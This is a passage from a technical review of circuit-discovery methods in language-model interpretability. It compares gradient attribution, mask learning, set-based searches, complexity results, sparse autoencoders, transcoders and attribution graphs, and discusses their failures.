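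Saturation also rules out using basic EAP with KL divergence, the metric that suited ACDC best. The KL divergence between the clean output and itself is zero, its minimum, so its slope at the clean point is zero in every direction and EAP would score every edge at 0. EAP-IG avoids this because most of its points lie away from the clean prompt. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Patching* that KL divergence counts all shifts in probability as equally bad, so the score doesn't show whether an edge helps or hinders the right answer.

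Redundant components saturate in the same way. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer that computes $1-\max(0,\,1-x-y)$ from the outputs $x$ and $y$ of two heads. When each output is either 0 or 1, this is an OR gate. If both are 1, ACDC deletes the edge from whichever head it tests first, because the other head alone keeps the result at 1, and then has to keep the second edge. The gradient at the clean point is zero for both heads, so a method that relies on it misses both.

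EAP-IG would do better here because it changes all the activations together and divides the joint effect among them. If both outputs rise together from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each head scores 0.5. Exact patching of either head alone gives 0. EAP-IG therefore succeeds in this case by departing from single-edge patching, although people usually describe it as a more accurate approximation to patching.

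### Repairs for particular failures

AtP*, which Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda published in 2024, addresses two weaknesses of attribution patching. The first is saturation in attention, which can make gradient methods miss the earlier "A" in an induction circuit even when replacing its key would change the attention weights a lot. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the computation.

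The second weakness is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the metric by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.9 through a later layer. The total effect is 0.1, and a modest error in either part can bring the estimate to zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the results, so the two large effects are less likely to cancel. The number of extra backward passes grows with the number of layers. The method can also bound the probability that it missed important components.

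Relevance patching (RelP), from 2025, keeps the activation difference in the EAP formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through a network using a separate rule for each type of layer. RelP still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. But someone has to choose suitable rules for the architecture, and the scores depend on that choice.

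Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a subtler problem in EAP-IG itself. The example with $L(a)$ assumed that $a$ moves from 0 to 3 at a steady rate. EAP-IG moves the input embeddings at a steady rate, and an activation deep in the model may hardly change for most of the path and then jump. Write $a^k$ for the activation at step $k$ of $K$ and $g^k$ for the slope there, going from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The two scores are

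$$\text{EAP-IG:}\;\; \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP:}\;\; \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big).$$

EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, while CEAP (conductance-based EAP) weights each slope by how far the activation moved during that step. Both use the same runs of the model, so they take the same amount of compute.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance, the score underlying CEAP, has a property they call additive order preservation, and that the integrated-gradients score lacks it. The property applies when an output is a sum of separate branches. If corrupting one branch changes the output more than corrupting another, the first should get the larger absolute score. This seems like a minimal requirement for a method that ranks edges.

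EAP-IG can rank two branches in the wrong order. Let the first branch be $L(a)$ again, but with $a = 3t^2$, where $t$ is the fraction of the path covered, and let the second change the output linearly by 1.2. The activation $a$ starts slowly and stays below 1, where the slope is −1, until $t \approx 0.58$, so the average slope along the path is about −0.58. EAP-IG multiplies this average by the total change in $a$, which gives the first branch a score of 1.73 in absolute value. The second branch scores 1.2, so EAP-IG ranks the first branch higher even though its true effect is smaller. Conductance counts the slope of −1 only over the change in $a$ from 0 to 1, so its scores match the true effects of 1 and 1.2.

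The guarantee covers branches whose outputs are summed, as component outputs are in the residual stream. It doesn't cover what a later nonlinear layer does with the sum, and it holds for the exact integral, which a few integration steps only approximate. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's and at least as stable across resampled prompts.

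### Doing without corrupted prompts

All of these methods subtract a corrupted activation from a clean one, so any incidental difference between the two prompts affects the scores. Good prompt pairs take work to build even for template tasks, and Zhang and colleagues point out that they are much harder to build for natural text or for behaviour that takes several steps.

Contextual decomposition avoids the second prompt by splitting activations in two. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adapted it from other kinds of network to transformers in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. To measure a head's contribution, they write its output as $\beta + \gamma$. The relevant part, $\beta$, is usually the head's deviation from its average activation, and $\gamma$ is the average. They then carry both parts forward through the model. A linear layer with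 weights $W$ turns them into $W\beta$ and $W\gamma$, and divides its constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. The head's score is the size of the relevant part that reaches a later component or the output.

Attention requires a further decision about how to classify products of a relevant part and an irrelevant part, because it multiplies a query by a key and each contains both. Suppose the query is 3 + 1 and the key is 2 + 1, with the relevant part first. The attention score is 4 × 3 = 12. The relevant parts multiply to 6, the irrelevant parts multiply to 1, and the mixed products add up to 5. Hsu and colleagues count only the 6 as relevant.

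They describe their equations as involving no approximation. The two parts do always add up to the real activation, but which part the mixed terms are assigned to is a convention. At the softmax step, if nothing relevant reaches the attention scores, the relevant scores are all zero. With ten tokens, for example, the softmax then gives each position 0.1, so the equations assign the relevant part an even spread of attention, whatever the head really attends to.

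Even so, the method does well on the usual test of matching circuits found by hand. Hsu and colleagues report that it cut the search from hours to seconds and separated the heads in three such circuits from the other heads with an average score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. EAP was about as fast and slightly worse on two of the three tasks. Hsu and colleagues' method can also score a head separately at each token position. The comparison covered only attention heads and has the usual weakness of treating hand-found circuits as the correct answer.

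Zhang and colleagues' Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA) uses paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. For each of 100 prompts, they write five paraphrases and calculate a gradient for each one, which measures how the task metric would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. They average these gradients over the paraphrases. The premise is that different wordings of a prompt should require the same computation, so whatever their gradients share belongs to the task and the rest is noise from the wording. Then they group each layer's attention heads into one block and its MLP matrices into another, and apply singular value decomposition to each block to find the few directions that account for most of the variation among the 100 averaged gradients.

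A unit's score is the product of two numbers. One measures how consistently the gradients of its block point the same way across prompts. The other measures how much of the block's main directions lies in that unit's own weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Simpler scores from the same gradients, based on their size or on their consistency alone, did much worse, so the method seems to depend on the decomposition.

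On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, SCA matched EAP and its variants on nine and did worse on three: gendered pronouns, a version of Greater-Than with prices, and people's professions. On those three, it needed roughly the top 20 to 40 heads to match what the EAP-IG variants achieved with the top 5 to 15. On IOI, the top ten heads from both SCA and EAP-IG all belonged to the published circuit. SCA did worse further down the list because it tends to miss the induction and duplicate-token heads.

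The results were less convincing on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. SCA kept pace on six of the twelve tasks and fell behind on three. Its ranking was noisy on one task, and the evaluation failed for every method on the two Greater-Than tasks.

SCA still needs some contrast, because its task metrics compare right answers with wrong ones and testing its ranking requires clean and corrupted prompts. It ranks heads and MLP matrices but does not score the edges between them. Because it takes gradients on ordinary prompts without averaging them along a path, it has no protection against saturation.

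### When the estimates are not good enough

Gradient methods have failed on some tasks. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied why language models fail to close brackets correctly. A typical prompt ends in "print(str(str(" and a number, and the model has to produce three closing brackets as one token. In a preliminary attempt, edge attribution patching found no reasonably faithful circuits, so Rai and colleagues used exact patching instead. This required so much computation that they searched only over attention heads and left every MLP block in the circuit.

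They give no scores or explanation for the failed attempt, so its significance is hard to judge. The metric may have caused the failure. Their exact patching used relative changes in probability, including the fall in the right answer's probability divided by its value after the patch. If a patch lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.09, this term is 0.81/0.09 = 9. A straight-line estimate from the clean point gives 0.9, even if it predicts the new probability exactly. With such a metric, EAP would underrate the most important heads, here by a factor of ten. A logit difference is much closer to linear in the outputs of the last components.

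The sensible compromise is to use gradient scores as a shortlist and patch the highest-ranked edges exactly. This catches edges with inflated scores but misses those that score low because of saturation, so it is also worth patching a random sample of the low-ranked edges. If several of those have large effects, the ranking is unreliable for that task and metric.

### Cost, inputs and known failures

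| Method | Cost | Inputs beyond the model and a metric | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge on every prompt; minutes to hours for GPT-2 small | Matched prompts and a threshold | Keeps only one input of an OR gate; results change with metric, threshold and edge order |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair | Matched prompts | Scores saturated edges at zero; cannot use KL divergence at the clean point |
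| EAP-IG | A forward and backward pass per step, often five steps | Matched prompts and a number of steps | Can misrank edges whose activations change unevenly along the path |
| AtP* | As attribution patching, plus backward passes that grow in number with depth | Matched prompts | Still a linear estimate outside the attention softmax |
| RelP | As EAP | Matched prompts and propagation rules for the architecture | Scores depend on the rules chosen |
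| CEAP | As EAP-IG | As EAP-IG | Its guarantee covers only branches that add up |
| Contextual decomposition | Seconds on the tasks tested | Average activations over a set of prompts | Splits products in attention by convention |
| SCA | 500 forward and backward passes; up to three minutes and about 50 GB of main memory for GPT-2 small | 100 prompts with five paraphrases each | Ranks units but not edges; less reliable on Pythia-160M |

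## Searching for sets of components that work together

Most automated methods score each head or edge separately and build a circuit from the highest scores. This works if the effects of components add up, but in the IOI circuit they do not. Ablating the name movers barely lowers the logit difference because the backup heads take over. A ranking based on ablation would therefore put the heads that write the answer near the bottom.

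### How self-repair hides a component

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named this behaviour after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They found that when one attention layer of a language model is ablated, another layer compensates. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious cause of backups. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the highest-scoring token. This could also hide damage, because if an ablation lowers that token's score and the MLP layers then lower it less, the output changes less than it otherwise would.

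In philosophers' standard example of this problem, which they call preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems not to have caused the break. One solution is to hold fixed a fact about what actually happened, that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. A fact held fixed in this way is called a witness.

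In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied this idea to GPT-2 small. Their witnesses are components downstream of the patched ones, pinned at their clean values so that they cannot compensate for the patch. Without pinning, corrupting the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 on the logit difference, compared with 0.14 for the primary name movers. With pinning, the effects were 0.60 for the backup heads and 1.16 for the primary heads, averaged over different choices of what to pin.

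The rock example explains the 0.14 but not the 0.74. Removing Billy's throw doesn't change the outcome either, so heads that act only as backups should score about zero. Either some of the backup heads already contribute in the intact model, or their corrupted values push towards the wrong name.

The general problem is interaction. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a logit difference of 3 falls to 2.9 without the primary head, stays at 3 without the backup and falls to 1 without both. The joint effect is then

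$$2 \;=\; \underbrace{0.1}_{\text{primary}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{backup}} + \underbrace{1.9}_{\text{interaction}},$$

and nearly all of it is missing from the two separate scores. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that a single-component patching score also mixes in interaction effects, which depend on the state of the other components. In the IOI circuit, this made heads whose importance depends on other heads either invisible or artificially inflated. Changing the estimator or the unit of analysis doesn't reliably fix this, as each remedy has its own predictable failures. Measuring every interaction directly would mean testing every subset of heads, which is infeasible even in GPT-2 small.

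### Learning which edges to keep

Mask learning avoids enumerating subsets by giving every edge an adjustable switch and training all the switches together. In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues used this approach in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. They freeze the model's weights and give the edge from sender $j$ to receiver $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. The receiver then reads

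$$\sum_{j<i}\big[\,z_{ji}\,a_j + (1-z_{ji})\,a_j'\,\big],$$

where $a_j$ is the sender's output in the masked model and $a_j'$ its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 replaces its value with the corrupted one. Because the masks can take values in between, gradient descent can adjust them. Training reduces the divergence between the masked model's predictions and the full model's while pushing the share of removed edges towards a target, and rounding the masks to 0 or 1 gives the circuit. The gradient for each edge therefore reflects a model in which many other edges are already partly off, whereas EAP scores each edge with all the others intact.

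On IOI with several templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit as faithful as the next-best method's, with 2.65 times fewer edges. It was also faster than the earlier methods on a version of the task with 100,000 examples. Bhaskar and colleagues then tested it on two models with known circuits, made with Tracr, a tool that compiles written programs into transformers. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. This is a fairly weak test of whether a method can handle interactions, because ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, passed a similar test when it replaced the activations of removed edges with zeros.

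The largest experiment used CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges in this graph. The model evaluated expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True", either from an instruction or from worked examples. For each kind of prompt, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit of roughly 1,500 edges (about 0.04% of the total) that matched the full model's performance. Each circuit also worked well on the other kind of prompt. The two shared 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges, whereas two random circuits of this size would share less than one edge on average. This is good evidence that the model uses much of the same machinery in both settings, though some of the shared edges may also serve many other tasks.

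Finding these circuits was easier than explaining them. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted one pair of heads: head 8.16 attends from an "and" or "or" to the token before it, and head 10.24 attends from the next operand back to that operator. This would let the pair evaluate a simple expression. But the same attention pattern appears when the first operand is a long nested expression that the model cannot yet have evaluated. They suggest, but did not test, that the model guesses the operand's value and verifies it later. Even in GPT-2 small, they displayed a gendered-pronoun circuit with only 55% accuracy because the better circuits had too many edges to draw.

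Mask learning tends to miss self-repair. If either of two routes can produce the answer, keeping both adds edges without improving the output, so the sparsity target favours dropping one.

### One ranking for every size

Edge Pruning needs a new training run for each circuit size, and the balance between faithfulness and sparsity takes tuning. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, remove the sparsity penalty and train a single ranking for all sizes. Each component has a score $s$, and at every training step the method draws a random budget $k$ and sets the masks to

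$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k,$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and a budget of 2 gives 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. Raising the budget raises every mask and never changes the order. Over many steps, the scores settle into an order that works reasonably well at every size, and the circuits nest inside one another like Russian dolls.

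The method is closely related to gradient methods. After one step of plain gradient descent, its scores are on average a version of integrated gradients, and later steps can correct these scores. Arora and colleagues found that poorly performing gradient methods gave fairly similar results to this method for attention heads but clearly different results for MLP blocks.

Matryoshka Attribution came first on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that many of the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a second measure, which is based on how often the circuit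 still favours the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, their method is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the units that make up the circuit.

### Searching for sets that break the behaviour

Both mask-learning methods look for components that are enough to keep the behaviour going. JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra*, usually looks for components whose corruption destroys it. It works as follows:

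1. Give every attention head an adjustable number, initially zero, that controls how likely the search is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of $k$ heads by adding random noise to these numbers and taking the $k$ largest each time.
3. Optionally, choose some downstream heads as witnesses and pin them at their clean values.
4. Corrupt all the heads in a set at once and measure the drop in logit difference.
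5. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent so that sets with large effects become more likely, and repeat.
6. Reduce $k$ when the leading heads stop changing or the steps for that size run out.

In GPT-2 small, the set size shrinks from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1, while in Llama-3.1-8B it starts at 142 and ends at 7. Large sets are likely to include both a head and its backup, which exposes their joint effect. Smaller sets then help separate the members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding one odd ball among twelve with three weighings of ever smaller groups.

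For the final ranking, JuntaLearner adds up each head's gradients recorded during training, after normalising each step and limiting how much a single step can contribute. It doesn't rank heads by their adjustable numbers because the optimiser rescales each head's updates, so a head with a large effect on a few steps can end up with the same number as one that has a small effect on every step.

The main tests covered five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated sequences, and tracking which object is in which box. The scores below are averages over all fifteen task–model pairs and give extra weight to small circuits. Necessity is the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is corrupted. "Signed" rankings put heads that help the right answer first, while "absolute" rankings ignore the direction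 of the effect.

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Exact single-head patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Exact single-head patching, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 |
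| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient methods, but with one setting per model it performs almost the same as patching heads one at a time. Keeping the sign of the single-head scores improves necessity by 0.08, and replacing those signed scores with learned sets adds another 0.01. The tuned results are somewhat inflated, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues picked the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each model and task pair using the same scores the table reports. The clearest gain was on Llama-3.1-8B, where the default setting beat every baseline on average.

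The evidence for pinning is weaker than the name-mover example suggests. None of the three default settings pins any witnesses. In a statistical model fitted to 572 training runs, pinning every eligible head lowered all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it lowered necessity and faithfulness more sharply, though it reduced the damage to other tasks relative to the damage to the target task. The same analysis favoured shrinking sets over single heads on every model and measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the clearest sign that sets matter, but each difference was smaller than one standard deviation of its uncertainty. Heads do interact, but these experiments do not show that accounting for interactions changes the ranking of heads much on standard tasks.

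JuntaLearner's more practical advantage is its speed on large models. Exact patching takes one run per head for each prompt pair, while JuntaLearner takes a fixed number of steps regardless of the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than exact patching.

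JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution each do best on the objective they train for. On MIB, an untuned run of JuntaLearner found circuits whose removal did more damage, while Matryoshka Attribution's small circuits were more faithful. We should expect this when a model has backup heads, because keeping one of two redundant heads is enough to preserve the behaviour, but removing the behaviour requires corrupting both. The question of which heads matter therefore has at least two correct answers, and researchers have to choose which one they want before running a search.

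### A search procedure that carries over

All these methods start from scratch for every new behaviour. *MechRL* trains an agent to prune the graph of GPT-2 small, rewarding it for removing edges and penalising it if faithfulness falls below a target. At each step, the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every edge leaving one component, or stop. When it removes a batch, it picks the edges one at a time and rescores the rest after each pick, so it can avoid deleting two edges that only matter together.

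The twelve training behaviours cover only three tasks, with four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion. The seven test behaviours include gendered pronouns, acronyms and capital cities. On a simple logic task, the trained agent kept 1,175 edges at a faithfulness of 0.83, and after a short period of extra training it kept 290 edges at 0.92. The agent seems to have learned something general about pruning, because agents trained from scratch on a test behaviour for more than twice as long as this extra training still returned circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger.

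The agent searches only the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG scores highest, so it can't select any edge that EAP-IG scores too low. Within those 3,000, it doesn't simply pick the highest-scoring edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept would be absent from a circuit of the same size chosen by score, and deleting them lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

ACDC still found smaller circuits on nine of the ten tasks, including one of 108 edges on the logic task. Each use of the trained agent takes about 2,500 runs of the model, compared with 3,400 to 20,000 for ACDC, but the extra training adds about 40,000 runs and the original training took about 600,000. For now, *MechRL* shows that the skill transfers, but it doesn't reduce the total computation needed to find circuits.

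### Why nobody can search every subset

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that, for many versions of the search problem, an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist, even one that avoids testing every subset. The results are for multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. One version asks whether a network has a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one given input. This problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and requiring the circuit to match on every possible input makes it harder still.

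Approximating the smallest circuit is also hard in general. Under similar conjectures, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close as one likes in relative size. Finding a small set of neurons to ablate or patch is hard in the same ways.

What an efficient search can guarantee is much weaker. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a network of six parts. Its output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Given inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the parts compute

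$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0 .$$

The duplicates cancel, so the output is just $x_2$ and $v_1$ alone reproduces it. A search that removes one part at a time never finds this out. It can drop $v_6$, but removing any other single part changes the output, so it stops with five parts where one would do. "Minimal" can therefore mean several things:

| Kind of minimality | What it guarantees | Example |
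|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it works | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit anywhere works | $v_1$ |

Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a quasi-minimal circuit that is faithful on a given input. They argue that ACDC-style searches are well suited to this easier problem, which would explain why these searches often return useful circuits that contain unnecessary parts.

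Removing parts one at a time produces a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores lack this property. For example, in the IOI study, the 13-head circuit matched the model more closely than the 26-head one. Hadad and colleagues restore the property, under certain conditions, by requiring proof that the circuit matches the model within a tolerance over whole ranges of inputs and patched values. For a small image classifier, certifying agreement over a range of inputs, without covering patched values, took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for a search that checked sampled inputs. Only 46.5% of the circuits from the faster search were robust over the same range, and the certified circuits were only slightly larger. Current verification tools cannot handle large language models.

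The hardness results describe worst cases, so they rule out guarantees, but a search may still give good results in practice. A trained network may have structure that makes its circuits easier to find than those in the networks built for the proofs, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. The theorems cover neurons in multilayer perceptrons, so they apply more directly to neuron-level searches in a transformer's MLP blocks than to searches over attention heads. Most of them also assume that the circuit must reproduce the network's output exactly. Whether allowing a small difference would make the problem easier is largely an open question.

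Exhaustive search is still feasible on a shortlist. Adolfi and colleagues show that it is manageable to check whether a behaviour survives whichever combination of components is removed from a chosen set, because the computation grows exponentially only with the size of that set. The three name movers and their eight backups have 2,048 subsets, few enough to ablate every one and measure all the interactions among the heads.

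## Choosing the unit: heads, neurons or learned features

A circuit made of whole heads and MLP blocks shows where a computation happens but often not what it is. For example, Mathwin and colleagues' pronoun circuit includes MLP block 7 at the word "is", but doesn't show which of the block's 3,072 neurons matter or what they detect. Large components also do different jobs in different texts. Induction heads normally copy whatever followed the earlier occurrence of a word, but in the IOI circuit they point back to the first "John", so a label that fits a head on one task may be wrong on another.

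The smaller units are single neurons and learned features, which a second network extracts from the model's activations. Much of the field moved to learned features in 2023, and in late 2026 several researchers argued for going back to neurons.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Neurons seemed a poor choice because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

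The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first concept is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting negative values to zero recovers 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are present together, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both come back at half strength. The scheme therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

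Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts along the diagonals of their shared activation space. Each neuron would respond to both concepts, but a rotation would separate the concepts completely.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

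A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b'.$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the size of $f$, which keeps all but a few features at zero on any given token. The nonzero features often correspond to something a person can name.

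SAE features describe what an activation contains, but the model's nonlinear MLP blocks still lie between one set of features and the next, so researchers use gradients to estimate the edges between them. In a replication of one such algorithm in GPT-2 small, reported in 2026, these edges explained little. The feature that contributed most just before the output promoted the model's top prediction for only two of five prompts: the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". After "Make America Great", which the model continues with "Again" at 95% probability, the top feature promoted capitalised transition words. Even for the two successful prompts, the features further upstream had no clear meaning or concerned casual exclamations, and two of the three were the same for both prompts.

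In the replication, individual features were often relevant to the text, but the feature circuits did not show why the model made its predictions. The replication covered five prompts in one small model, so it can't show that feature circuits fail in general. The researchers attributed the failure to using features that each approximate the model at a single place. They inferred this from Anthropic's success with features that span layers, but did not test such features on the same five prompts.

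A transcoder deals with the MLP problem directly. It reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it can stand in for the block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \operatorname{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}.$$

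Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP block in layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits than separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this path into features in layer 1. The shorter circuit is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the longer one, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the shorter circuit hides it.

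### An attribution graph for one prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised the answer.

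They start with a replacement model, which swaps the MLP blocks for 30 million transcoder features and keeps the attention layers. A replacement model on its own is a rough copy. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best one chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues left out easy cases, where the original was at least 80% confident.)

To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values the real model produced. The error terms force the outputs to match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the copy and the real model use the same mechanisms.

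With everything else frozen, the input to each feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The nodes are active features, token embeddings and error terms. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ sums all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Each term $a_s w_{s\to t}$ is one edge of the attribution graph. In a made-up example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature contributes 2 to it.

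Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A person then groups features with similar roles.

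In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital, and the two routes meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the model seems to use both the shortcut and the two-step route.

The graph describes the corrected copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced answers that were not capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

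The swap is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Some of the other agreement between predicted and observed effects is less informative, because the intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees the predicted direct effects on features before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues rightly give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

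"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and it draws its examples from those successes.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Frozen attention is probably the most serious limitation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The attribution graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it does not show that the model attended to that "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. Elhage and colleagues had explained this step in two-layer models. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features active at option B but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

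Error terms have no inputs, so tracing stops wherever it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graph also includes only active features, so it omits any feature that matters because it is off. For example, Claude has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question, a researcher has to know that the declining features were off, but has to suspect this in advance to look for it.

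Each graph covers a single prompt, and generalising from it is hard. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the features even narrower. The weights between features don't depend on the prompt, but interference of the kind Turner and colleagues studied makes most of them hard to interpret.

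The labels can be wrong too. For two-digit addition, researchers can plot a feature's response to all 10,000 problems, and these plots exposed many mistakes in labels based on ordinary text. One feature that seemed to represent sums ending in 5 actually detected a 6 being added to a 9. Researchers have no such complete check for a feature about a concept like refusal.

Within these limits, the graphs have some ability to predict the effects of interventions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the corrected copy and the real model in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew over further layers, so a long chain of edges is less reliable than a short one.

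### The return to neurons

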